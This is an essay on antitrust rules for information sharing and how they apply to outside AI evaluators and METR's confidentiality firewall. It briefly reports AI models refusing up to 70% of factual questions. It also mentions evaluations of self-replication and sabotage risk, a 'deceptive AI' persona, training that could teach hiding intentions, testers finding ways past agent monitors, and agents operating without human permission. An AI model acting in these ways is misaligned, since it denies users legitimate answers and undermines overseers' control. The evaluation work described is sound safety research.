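Agri Stats, a company in Fort Wayne, Indiana, collected data from all the major US chicken, pork and turkey processors and sold it back to them in reports. The government's complaint, printed in the Federal Register with the proposed settlement in *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), describes in unusual detail how such a business works.

When a processor subscribed, a specialist spent two to three weeks connecting its accounts to Agri Stats' systems. Agri Stats could then download the processor's ledgers directly, including the buyer and price for each sale. It audited the data, converted everything to common measures and returned books of reports hundreds of pages long. The chicken sales reports came out each Thursday and covered the previous week. Agri Stats masked some of the data but told subscribers which companies and plants had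 taken part.

A sales report might show a processor how its price for one kind of packaged chicken breast compared with the national average, how it ranked among the sellers, and how much more it would earn by charging the average. If its price was the fifth highest of six, a customer who objected to an increase would have few cheaper alternatives. Agri Stats also sold advice, which an executive at the pork processor Smithfield summed up as "Just raise your price." Its account managers pointed out products whose prices might be raised, and one employee often advised several competing processors.

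Supermarkets, restaurants, farmers and workers could not buy Agri Stats' reports. An Agri Stats employee told one restaurant group that it would not be "a good situation for us" if the group quoted Tyson's profits to Tyson during a negotiation.

The reports also covered output. In 2009, the head of Sanderson Farms, a large chicken producer, told investors that expanding made no sense because information from Agri Stats showed that "nobody's going to ramp up". The information let him conclude this without asking his competitors for a promise.

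Some processors wanted to know who else would join. When Agri Stats sought data from every Tyson pork plant, it promised Tyson that JBS and Hormel would also take part fully, and it kept Tyson informed while it recruited them. Goddu had used the same method on the toy makers, though he was asking them to cut others off rather than share data. When Seaboard temporarily left the pork reports in 2017, a Smithfield executive wrote to ask when it would be back.

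The government's economist, Marc Rysman, found that processors were almost twice as likely to raise a price that Agri Stats had shown to be low as to cut one that it had shown to be high. In a competitive market, the two should happen at roughly the same rate. He also found that when Agri Stats suspended its pork and turkey reports in response to private lawsuits, pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6%, after accounting for other influences.

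These falls are large, but the lawsuits may also have made the processors more cautious in other ways. Rysman's findings on bacon are a useful check because Agri Stats both started and stopped reporting on it. Bacon prices rose by over 20% after the reports began and fell by about 8.6% after they ended. No court weighed any of this evidence in the government's case, which Agri Stats settled in May 2026, shortly before the trial, without admitting anything.

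### RealPage and the landlords

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six property management companies as defendants in January 2025. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's products used confidential data from competing landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, to recommend a rent for each flat. Unlike the meat processors, which could more or less see their rivals' data, landlords received recommendations based partly on their rivals' leases without seeing the leases themselves.

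The government also objected to features that it said pushed competitors' rents up together. For example, rules called "guardrails" overrode the software's ordinary calculations in ways that tended to raise rents. Landlords also discussed pricing strategies and market trends at RealPage's user meetings.

Under President Biden, the Department had argued that competitors commit a per se violation when they knowingly combine their secret data in an algorithm, rely on it to set prices and expect the others to do the same. Courts have disagreed. In *Duffy v. Yardi Systems* (2024), a federal judge in Seattle held that the per se rule applied to landlords' alleged joint use of pricing software. But *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission Regarding Guidance*, by the think tank ITIF, points out that the judge in the renters' lawsuits against RealPage declined to infer a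 per se illegal agreement, because landlords had rejected as many as 10% to 20% of the software's recommendations. The government's November 2025 settlement with RealPage left the question unresolved, since its terms restrict the company's use of data whichever rule applies.

With narrow exceptions, RealPage may not use other landlords' private data when it recommends a rent, but it may train its models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from a current lease. Most leases last 12 months, so newer data would often show a rent that somebody was still paying. The models also may not identify patterns for any area smaller than a state, and future models may identify them only at the national level.

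In May, Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* that a federal judge had approved the settlement. North Carolina's own case continued, according to WSOC-TV in Charlotte. Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords, had already paid $7 million to settle with several states and agreed not to use RealPage to set rents.

### What the middlemen may still do

Both settlements let the companies stay in business and keep collecting confidential data from competing firms. The table gives the main terms of the Agri Stats settlement and of the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) on RealPage.

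| Term | Agri Stats | RealPage |
|---|---|---|
| What it may collect | Production, cost and labour data. Sales data only for limited uses, without buyers' names and out of account managers' reach | Any data from landlords that it will use as the settlement allows |
| What it may give a client | The client's own data, and totals and averages for the industry | Recommendations that use the client's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
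| Minimum age of competitors' data | 45 days on average, and 90 days for production decisions | 12 months, and only for training models |
| Minimum number of contributors | Three, with none above 70%, in reports that cover at least half of US sales | None, because clients may not receive competitors' data even as averages |
| Access for outsiders | Anyone in the US may buy most reports | No requirement |
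| Outside monitor | Seven years | Three years, with a possible extension of 18 months |

Agri Stats must stop selling its sales reports. In its other reports, it may not name participants, rank them or say how many there are. Its subsidiary Express Markets may continue to publish average chicken prices because those reports are less detailed and anyone can buy them. It may add a product only if at least five processors make that product, none has more than half of the sales, and three meat buyers have asked for the figures.

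The rule on account managers is perhaps the most relevant to an evaluator. Agri Stats' audit team is allowed to see some sales data that colleagues who advise processors are not. The government evidently thought it acceptable for one firm to hold several competitors' secrets if the staff who talk to clients cannot see the most sensitive ones. Similarly, RealPage's advisers may discuss a landlord's rents with that landlord but may not draw on another landlord's private data when they do.

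The limit of three contributors is fairly weak protection on its own. Suppose three processors account for 70%, 20% and 10% of a published average cost. If the 20% processor has a rough idea of those shares, it can subtract its own figure, and seven-eighths of what remains reflects the largest company's costs. The ban on naming or counting participants makes this harder, but companies in an industry with only a few large firms can guess who the participants are without a list.

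Critics thought the settlement was too lenient. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* objected that the firm's consultants could still meet competing processors, with only an unenforceable promise not to give advice on prices. Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the same organisation, said in Agri-Pulse's *Proposed settlement would limit Agri Stats reporting* that processors could get around the settlement by publishing more of their data. The limits do cover only non-public information. Publication would at least let supermarkets see the same figures, but processors could still monitor each other.

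Agri Stats's promise about advice is stronger than the critics suggest, because it is written into the proposed settlement and the government can ask a court to hold the firm in contempt if it breaks a specific term. The settlement becomes a final judgment only if a judge finds it in the public interest, but Agri Stats agreed to follow it in the meantime.

### Sharing a supplier without sharing data

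Las Vegas Strip hotels owned or run by Caesars, Wynn and others also used pricing software from the same company, Cendyn. The software recommended room prices, and Cendyn advertised that customers accepted 90% of its recommendations. Hotel guests sued, saying that this had raised prices, but the Ninth Circuit ruled for the hotels in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025).

Each hotel gave Cendyn private data about its own prices and occupancy, but the guests never alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's private data to advise another. The competitors' prices in the software came from public sources. The hotels had also started using the software at different times over about ten years, which made it hard to argue that they had adopted it together. The trial judge found too little to suggest a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, and the guests dropped that claim on appeal. They argued instead that the hotels'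 separate contracts with Cendyn had together raised prices, and that the court should at least apply the rule of reason.

Bea disagreed because the contracts left each hotel free to set its own prices and did not weaken its incentive to win guests from the others. He compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels their guests like to sleep late. The hotels might all start charging for late check-out, but they would still be competing. He wrote that if the plaintiffs were right, a business could not safely hire a firm that its competitors already used.

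Bea also denied that the contracts were vertical in the antitrust sense. Cendyn's software was not an input to providing a hotel room, so the company was more like a tax adviser than a supplier. He thought the contracts looked like ordinary sales contracts and held that they did not restrain trade in hotel rooms at all. By this reasoning, two AI labs would not need to justify independently hiring the same evaluator.

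The reasoning does not cover an evaluator that shares what it learns. In a footnote, Bea wrote that the analysis "might change" if Cendyn had shared each hotel's confidential information with the others. This explains much of the difference between Cendyn and RealPage, which the government accused of combining competitors' confidential information. Nobody accused Cendyn of that.

The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* (2025) reports that the group urged a larger panel of judges to rehear the case, objecting that Bea had required the guests to show a causal link between the contracts and a restraint before he would consider the contracts' effects. The objection has some merit, because software that gives every hotel similar advice could weaken competition without pooling any data. But Bea would answer that competitors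 may lawfully follow the same advice as long as they have not agreed to. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 20 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026), so the ruling stands in California and the other western states.

### Four labs and the old safety zone

In 1996, the Justice Department and the FTC published policy statements on health care that described a "safety zone", a set of conditions under which they would not normally challenge an exchange of information. The safety zone lasted almost three decades, and companies in other industries relied on it too. A third party had to manage the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. At least five participants had to contribute to each statistic, and none could account for more than 25% of it. The results also had to be general enough that nobody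 could work out another participant's figures.

The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, calling them outdated and too permissive about information sharing, and the FTC followed that July. ITIF argues that no legal or economic development justified the withdrawals. Exchanges outside the safety zone were never automatically illegal, but companies inside it had known they were probably safe. The Agri Stats settlement is looser than the zone on the age of data, the number of contributors and each contributor's maximum share. It compensates by banning the sales reports and opening most of the rest to the public.

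Suppose an evaluator tests unreleased models from four labs and tells each lab the average score. The evaluator is a third party, so it meets the first condition. But it has only four of the required five contributors, and more labs may not be available. If the scores count equally, each lab supplies 25% of the average, which is the most allowed. Any other weighting, such as by number of users, would put at least one lab over the limit. The scores would also have to be more than three months old, and by then some of the models would probably be on sale.

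The minimum of five matters because a lab can work out more about its rivals' scores when the average covers fewer labs. Suppose labs A, B, C and D score 62, 80, 74 and 64 out of 100, so the average is 70. Lab A knows its own score and can do the following arithmetic.

| What lab A knows | Calculation | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| The average of all four is 70 | 4 × 70 − 62 = 218 | Its rivals average about 72.7, and none scored below 18 |
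| The average, and B's score of 80 | 218 − 80 = 138 | C and D average 69, and neither scored below 38 |
| The average, and the scores of B and C | 138 − 74 = 64 | D's exact score |
| The average of A and B alone is 71 | 2 × 71 − 62 = 80 | B's exact score |

If an average covers only two labs, each can work out the other's score. Rounding hardly helps. If lab A scored 62 and the average is rounded to 71, lab A can still tell that B scored between 79 and 81. An average of four labs hides the individual scores fairly well at first, but lab A still learns that it is behind. That may be what it most wants to know when deciding whether to release a model now or spend another two months on it.

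The protection also weakens as other facts come out. Labs often publish test results when they release a model, and each published score removes one unknown. Repeated averages weaken the protection more. If the average rises from 70 to 74 the next month while lab A's score stays at 62, lab A's rivals have gained a total of 16 points. If lab A has heard that only D had a new model to test, it knows D's score rose by 16 points. If it had also worked out D's earlier score of 64, it knows the new model scored 80.

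A fifth lab would add one more unknown score, but these problems would remain because lab A could still subtract any score it knew. The zone's last condition, that nobody can discern another participant's data, therefore matters more than having five participants, and an evaluator would have to recheck it whenever a lab published something.

### The agencies' position in 2026

Under President Trump, the Justice Department has continued to take a strict view of information sharing. In early 2026 it filed statements of interest in two private lawsuits, giving its view of the law without taking a position on who should win. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) summarises both.

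On 27 February, the Department addressed a case about frozen potato companies that had shared data through a service called PotatoTrack. It argued that competitors may be acting together if they share information, each expecting the others to do the same, even if all of it goes through a third party. The box makers' phone calls had worked in much the same way. The Department also rejected the idea that figures are harmless merely because they describe the past and combine several companies' data.

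On 25 March, the Department filed a statement in a lawsuit by turkey buyers over Agri Stats. It said that plaintiffs do not have to show that competitors exchanged data on individual companies. They also do not need a statistical comparison of prices before and after the exchange, because they can rely on indirect evidence of harm. In both cases, the Department said that courts should not presume that an exchange is reasonable.

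An average score from an AI evaluator would not necessarily be illegal, but a lab could not settle the question just by showing that the evaluator had released only an average.

Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Department's antitrust division, talked about AI companies at a conference on 16 April. According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), he said the Department wanted America to be a giant in AI but also wanted to make sure that companies weren't breaking the rules on information sharing and collaboration, which he called "something we talk about every single day". Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Assefi declined to discuss that arrangement but said he was open to "creative solutions".

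Companies that want to propose such solutions have little official guidance. On 23 February, the Justice Department and the FTC asked the public what new guidelines on collaboration between competitors should contain, and asked specifically about data sharing and algorithmic pricing. They had withdrawn the old guidelines in December 2024. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who had opposed the withdrawal, said it had "left millions of businesses in the dark". The agencies had still not issued new guidelines when Arnold & Porter reviewed their work in mid-April.

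ITIF asked the agencies to restore the health-care safety zone as a minimum and then add wider protection for data that is old, anonymous or combined. It also asked them to presume that a collaboration is lawful if the participants together have no more than 20% of the market. It suggested reviving a rule that protected a joint research venture if at least three independent competitors outside it had the means and incentive to do similar research.

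The largest AI labs would get little from these proposals as they stand. Four of them together would probably exceed the 20% limit, and if all four joined one research venture, fewer than three comparable labs might remain outside it. The restored zone would still require five contributors to every average. The extra protection for combined data might help them, but ITIF did not say how many companies' data an evaluator would have to combine.

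## Outside testers begin to see several labs' unreleased models, 2022 to 2025

In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4, which it released the following March. They included ARC Evals, a small team at a California nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center. The team tested whether GPT-4 could acquire money and computing power and copy itself to other machines. ARC Evals also evaluated Anthropic's Claude 2 before its release, so by mid-2023 one group had seen unreleased models from both companies. That December, ARC Evals became an independent nonprofit and renamed itself METR.

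### Informal pilots

OpenAI gave the team several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. The team also could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task), which might have brought out abilities that ordinary use did not.

METR later wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should regard this work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit. It had signed nondisclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the labs, and there was no formal expectation that the results would affect a decision to release a model. These terms made oversight weak but carried little antitrust risk, because an evaluator barred from telling outsiders anything cannot pass messages between its clients without breaking its contracts.

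The special access then seems to have stopped. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, found no sign that METR had received any since the first half of 2023, and suggested that other evaluators had little either. Many people in AI safety had assumed that METR routinely saw models before release.

### Evaluators with several clients

By 2025, several outside groups were working for more than one lab. Apollo Research, a London organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Both companies also used Irregular (then called Pattern Labs) and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

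METR's work for the two companies began to overlap as well. It evaluated GPT-5 for OpenAI before the model's release in early August 2025. On 20 August, Anthropic sent METR a confidential draft about the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work, and its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) followed on 28 October. METR then evaluated another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, before its release in November. At first only a small METR team could see the Anthropic material, but METR later shared information about the draft and its review with the rest of its core staff.

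METR's *Progress Report* (2025) also set out a plan to assess the risks at each company separately and combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry. METR carried out a version of this plan with four companies in early 2026.

### The government institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute after hosting the first international AI safety summit in 2023, and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. The institute tests the most advanced models for capabilities and risk of misuse.

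The United States created a counterpart to the British institute at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with the British institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the agreements as not legally binding. By the end of the year, the two institutes had jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

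The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept the arrangement. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that CAISI had renegotiated its two existing agreements to reflect the administration's priorities. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceXAI), bringing the total to five companies. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often gave it models with reduced safeguards or none, and staff from other agencies could take part in the evaluations. NIST said the agreements supported "information-sharing" but did not explain who would share what.

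In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI models with advanced hacking skills. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models the order covers. The government then asks participating companies for up to 30 days' access before they release such a model to selected "trusted partners". Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reported that the administration settled the details in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. The administration did not publish those details, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

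By November, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent director, and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

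The two governments had also disagreed over access. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute new models before release. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

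### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models without an intermediary. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already on sale, though each company relaxed some of its safeguards for the other. Both published their findings on the same day in August. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that the companies wanted to find blind spots in their own testing.

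The results were useful and sometimes embarrassing. In one test of factual accuracy, for example, Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused far fewer but got more wrong.

OpenAI and Anthropic were competitors who had agreed directly with each other, so a plaintiff would not need to establish a rim. But they had agreed to test products rather than restrict them, and either could have learned a good deal by buying ordinary access to the other's models. OpenAI did not include GPT-5, which it had not yet released. The public could also read the findings, unlike the salary surveys that Exxon and the other oil companies kept to themselves.

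Labs can therefore swap public models fairly safely, but these swaps cannot replace most of what evaluators do. A lab would be reckless to show its closest competitor an unreleased model or explain how it trained one, though it might do either for METR under a nondisclosure agreement.

### What an evaluator learns

The Anthropic review shows how much an evaluator can learn. METR saw the full draft, an internal critique of it, and the evidence Anthropic used to decide that Opus 4 stayed below one of its danger thresholds. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of the systems that monitor its models. It also asked about a "deceptive AI" persona that appeared in early versions of the model, and interviewed an employee.

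Some of this information concerned training. Anthropic gave METR an estimate of how much more "effective compute" it had used for Opus 4 than for an earlier model. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as extra computation. If a rival learned that the increase was, say, fourfold, it could compare the two models' public test scores and estimate what it would gain from the same increase before spending the money.

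Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

The published version left out technical details of how Anthropic filters data and trains models, how its models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research. METR agreed that publishing these details would plausibly help competitors. Its staff therefore knew facts that Anthropic wanted to keep from competitors such as OpenAI, in the same months that METR was working on OpenAI's models.

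An evaluator also learns things its reports don't need to include, such as which labs are its clients and roughly when a new model will go on sale. If it receives a version without safeguards, it can compare that with the safeguarded version to see how well the safeguards work.

### How a secret could reach a rival

The table separates documented events from possible ones. None of the documented events shows that a rival received a lab's secret against the lab's wishes.

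| Route | Documented | Only possible |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | Anthropic checked METR's review for confidential information before publication and changed nothing | A report includes a detail that helps a rival more than anyone expected |
| Conversation | Anthropic allowed METR to talk to Apollo about an early version of Opus 4 | A tester tells someone at a rival lab about an unreleased model |
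| Reused tests | METR asked OpenAI to confirm a list of assumptions about GPT-5, then gave Anthropic a similar list | A lab works out from a new test what another lab's model can do |
| Staff moves | A former OpenAI data scientist joined METR, and the US institute's first director joined Anthropic | Someone uses one lab's secrets while working for another |
| Silence | METR warns its staff that denying access to a model can reveal information | A rival works out which lab has a model in testing |

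Anthropic had permitted the conversation with Apollo, so it did not breach confidentiality. But both evaluators also tested OpenAI's models, and such permission means more people know one lab's secrets while working with another.

Reused tests are harder to control, because an evaluator improves its tests by using them. Suppose an evaluator has 50 hacking tasks, and no public model has solved more than 30. Lab A's unreleased model solves 48, so the evaluator writes 20 harder tasks. A month later, lab B submits a model and finds the new tasks in its own logs. Lab B can guess that somebody has a model for which the old tasks were too easy, even though the evaluator has told it nothing. In 2025 METR was building longer tasks because leading models could already complete many of its old ones. That was public knowledge, but a change made in response to an unreleased model would not be.

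Testers also carry skills from one lab to the next. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents. In October, it reported that another three-week exercise had found weaknesses at OpenAI. A tester who has learned how to get past one company's monitor will naturally try the same tricks on the next. This could make both companies safer, and it would be perverse to ask testers to forget what they know. But if Anthropic paid to develop an unusual defence, a tester might recommend it to OpenAI without remembering where the idea came from.

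Staff who move between labs and evaluators can carry knowledge in either direction. METR's economist presumably arrived knowing a good deal about OpenAI, and an official who joins a lab may have seen its rivals' test results. Neither move is evidence of a leak. Few people have the skills for this work, so a ban on such moves would leave evaluators short of staff.

If an evaluator truthfully says that it isn't testing models from labs A, B or C, then declines to comment on lab D, it effectively reveals that lab D has a model in testing. METR therefore treats even a denial as a possible accidental disclosure. Outside news can also give competitors clues. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the British institute for the second time in a month, and a competitor could guess from this that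 Anthropic had something new.

### Why a federal agency is not a defendant

If CAISI carried promises between labs as Goddu did between toy makers, customers could not sue it under the Sherman Act. The Act applies to a "person", which includes companies and associations, but the Supreme Court has held that the federal government is not one. In *Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), a company that made mail sacks accused the US Postal Service of suppressing competition. Congress had allowed people to sue the Postal Service, but the Court held unanimously that the Act did not apply, because the Postal Service was part of the government. CAISI is an office inside a cabinet department, so it is even more clearly part of the government.

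A private testing company does not become part of the government by working for CAISI, and the labs remain persons under the Act whoever tests their models. If the labs agreed among themselves through an official, their agreement would still be a rim, and they could still be liable for it. They might be worse off than with a private hub, because plaintiffs could collect damages only from the labs.

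### Official approval as a defence

Oil companies lost in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) after arguing that they had only done what the government wanted. The labs might respond with the same argument.

In the early 1930s, new wells in East Texas flooded the market, and small refiners with little storage had to sell surplus gasoline cheaply. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 allowed industries to adopt codes of fair competition with the president's approval, and officials worked with the oil companies to steady prices. In 1935, large oil companies in the Midwest began buying the surplus. Each took one or more small refiners as "dancing partners" and bought the gasoline those refiners could not sell elsewhere. The amounts were modest, but many wholesale contracts followed the daily market price, so removing the cheapest gasoline raised the price of much of the rest.

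The companies said that federal officials had known about the buying and encouraged it. Justice William O. Douglas answered that it would not matter if officials had "winked at them or tacitly approved them", because Congress had set out a procedure for obtaining immunity and the companies had not followed it. The 1933 Act's codes had also collapsed by mid-1935, while the buying continued. Douglas's rule is strict but sensible, since otherwise any friendly official could suspend the Sherman Act without Congress's approval.

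The Court applied similar reasoning in *Otter Tail Power v. United States* (1973), where an electricity company relied on its contracts with a federal agency. The Court held that government contracting officers have no power to grant immunity from the Act.

Labs would therefore take a serious risk if they agreed to hold back certain models because a CAISI official had suggested it. Their agreements with CAISI do not change the law, and a president cannot repeal a statute by executive order. Official involvement would still make a criminal prosecution less likely, and under the rule of reason it could support the labs' claim that they had acted for safety. The labs may also lobby together for a mandatory delay, since the Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that the Act does not prohibit joint efforts to influence legislation. That holding does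 not entitle them to agree on a delay of their own while they wait for Congress.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 provides a procedure that might suit the labs. It gives companies an antitrust defence if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defence. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the agreement's purpose, and officials must attend the meetings and keep records. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. NIST's announcements of its agreements with the labs do not mention any such approval.

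### Secrecy laws for officials

A federal employee who leaks a lab's secrets can go to prison, whereas an evaluator's employee may face only a lawsuit and dismissal, unless the leak amounts to trade secret theft. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's confidential business information without legal authority faces up to a year in prison, a fine and the loss of their job. The Act is broad, covering a company's methods of work and confidential statistics as well as its formulas and designs. A company cannot sue under the Act, but the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that a company can ask a court to stop an agency from making an unlawful disclosure.

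The Act may not cover former federal employees, because its wording refers to someone who is a federal employee. The general law against stealing trade secrets would still apply to them.

A rival might also request test results under the Freedom of Information Act. The government can withhold confidential commercial information, and the Supreme Court made this easier in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) by holding that a company need not prove that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. Trump's 2026 order, as published in the Federal Register, adds requirements on nondisclosure and insider risk for the models it covers.

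These rules mainly protect the labs from unwanted disclosure. They would help customers less if the labs wanted to share information with each other through officials who had the authority to pass it on.

### The British institute

The AI Security Institute is also part of a government department, but British law leads to a similar result for a different reason. The Competition Act 1998 binds the Crown but exempts it from fines. The main question is whether a public body is acting as an "undertaking", meaning that it engages in economic activity. A government office that tests models for public safety and does not sell its services probably isn't an undertaking, so a regulator would have difficulty treating it as Umbro was treated in the football-shirt case.

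The labs are undertakings, and official encouragement would not excuse them in Britain either. The leading authority is *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003), a pre-Brexit European ruling about Italian match makers. Under that ruling, companies can escape penalties for past conduct that national law required, but not for conduct that the state merely encouraged. British ministers can, however, themselves exempt an agreement for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy. They did so in 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate food supplies during the pandemic. In the United States, this would have required a procedure laid down by Congress.

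Britain has no general equivalent of the American Trade Secrets Act, and the Official Secrets Act 1989 mainly covers matters such as security, defence and foreign relations. If a lab's commercial secrets leaked from the institute, the lab would rely mostly on its contract and the law of confidence, much as it would after a leak from METR.

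## How METR kept four labs' information apart, February to August 2026

METR began assessing Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together on 16 February 2026, and the next day it published an outline of how it protects what companies tell it. Its firewall is the set of rules and technical barriers that keep what it learns at one lab from reaching another, and it works mostly by limiting which employees learn a secret. But METR had to write a public report that drew on confidential information from all four companies, and that spring attackers twice targeted its computer systems.

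### Levels, codenames and secret copies

METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed within a single project. The levels cover the models it tests, its relationships with labs, its policy work and its funding. Staff put the level at the start of Slack channel and document names, so nobody has to remember how secret something is. The software also blocks sharing a document outside METR unless someone has marked it for sharing. This mainly stops people from forwarding the wrong file, and it works only if they label things correctly. In spring 2026, METR put some data in the wrong place.

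When a lab gives METR an unreleased model, METR assigns it an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call the developer the "playful-panda lab". A visitor who overhears them, or sees a meeting's name on the screen outside a conference room, learns very little. A colleague who notices the playful-panda team suddenly working late can still guess that a launch is near, but not which lab's.

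METR's evaluation software lets only the researchers evaluating a model send it prompts or read what it writes. An employee working with a rival lab can't browse the transcripts, and neither can a hacker who takes over that employee's account. The restriction doesn't stop researchers who have already read the transcripts from using or sharing what they learned.

METR also makes a secret copy of its code for each evaluation, even though the agents it uses (software that lets a model run commands and use tools) are public and its core team can see the code that analyses the results. The copy is needed because a change to the code can reveal what a model is like. For example, a researcher might raise the time limit for each task from 8 hours to 40 because an unreleased model is still making progress after 8. Anyone who saw that change in the shared code could guess the reason. The secret copy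 hides the change, but METR's tasks and methods remain available to more of its staff, so a lab could still notice harder tasks that METR had written in response to a rival's model.

### What staff may say

An evaluator may well have friends at the labs. METR trains each new employee individually, with someone playing a curious acquaintance who asks sensitive questions, and its policy includes standard answers. This should help employees who are caught off guard by such questions. It won't stop someone who wants to share information, so METR also relies on background checks and limits what each person knows.

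METR also warns staff about poorly soundproofed rooms and about betting on prediction markets. An employee who knows that a lab has just submitted a model could bet on a release by June, and other traders might notice the price move.

Staff may comment on labs using only public information. They may say that one company's model did better than another's in METR's tests, or that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends. They should avoid saying that no lab has anything close to a particular ability. Most people saying this would be guessing, but if the speaker has tested unreleased models from three labs, a listener at the fourth learns that none of the three is ahead. The policy makes an exception for official communications, whose wording METR can at least check first.

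When someone makes a mistake, METR logs it and reviews what went wrong. It has a Slack channel for reporting possible mistakes, and it praises people who are careful. This probably helps, since people who expect blame tend to hide their mistakes, but the log can't include mistakes that nobody noticed.

### What one person remembers

Suppose a researcher tests lab A's unreleased model in March, and it completes 80% of a set of hacking tasks. In June she tests lab B's model, which completes 60%. Lab B's staff think this is a record and ask whether she was surprised. She can't mention lab A, so she says the result was about what she expected, which makes lab B suspect that a competitor is ahead.

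Codenames and access controls can't stop an evaluator from passing what she learned from one lab's unreleased model to a competitor, because she can do so without opening a forbidden file or naming the lab. METR could prevent this by keeping anyone who has tested a lab's unreleased model away from that lab's competitors, at least until the model is released. METR's public account of its policy includes no such rule, and the rule would be hard to follow. METR lists about 25 technical staff on its website. Dividing them among four labs would leave about six for each, and nobody who could write a report on all four.

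METR's work on different labs also overlapped in time. Besides the report on the four companies, it released three reviews or tests of Anthropic's work between March and May and an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, according to *Updates*, its dated list of publications.

### How METR wrote one report about four companies

For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR investigated whether AI agents inside the four companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have done so on a small scale but could not have made the operation very hard to stop.

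METR could read the raw written reasoning of the internal models it tested. It also used information about model architecture and training, and about incidents the companies had reported to it privately. Apart from release dates, this covers most of what METR classifies as highly sensitive.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which non-public facts about itself METR could publish, and could ask METR to omit a fact or hide which company it concerned. METR then wrote the public report and released it on 19 May. The agreements gave no company a right to approve the public report, but METR sent all of them a draft a week in advance and made minor edits in response to their comments.

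Outsiders can't check the private reports. METR could most easily have told Google something about Meta in a report that only Google would read. There is no sign that METR did so, and Meta would have had good reason to stop working with METR if it had. The advance draft raises a smaller concern, since it let four rivals see each other's approved facts a week before the public did. But each company had already agreed to publish those facts, and a lab could hardly change its plans much in a week.

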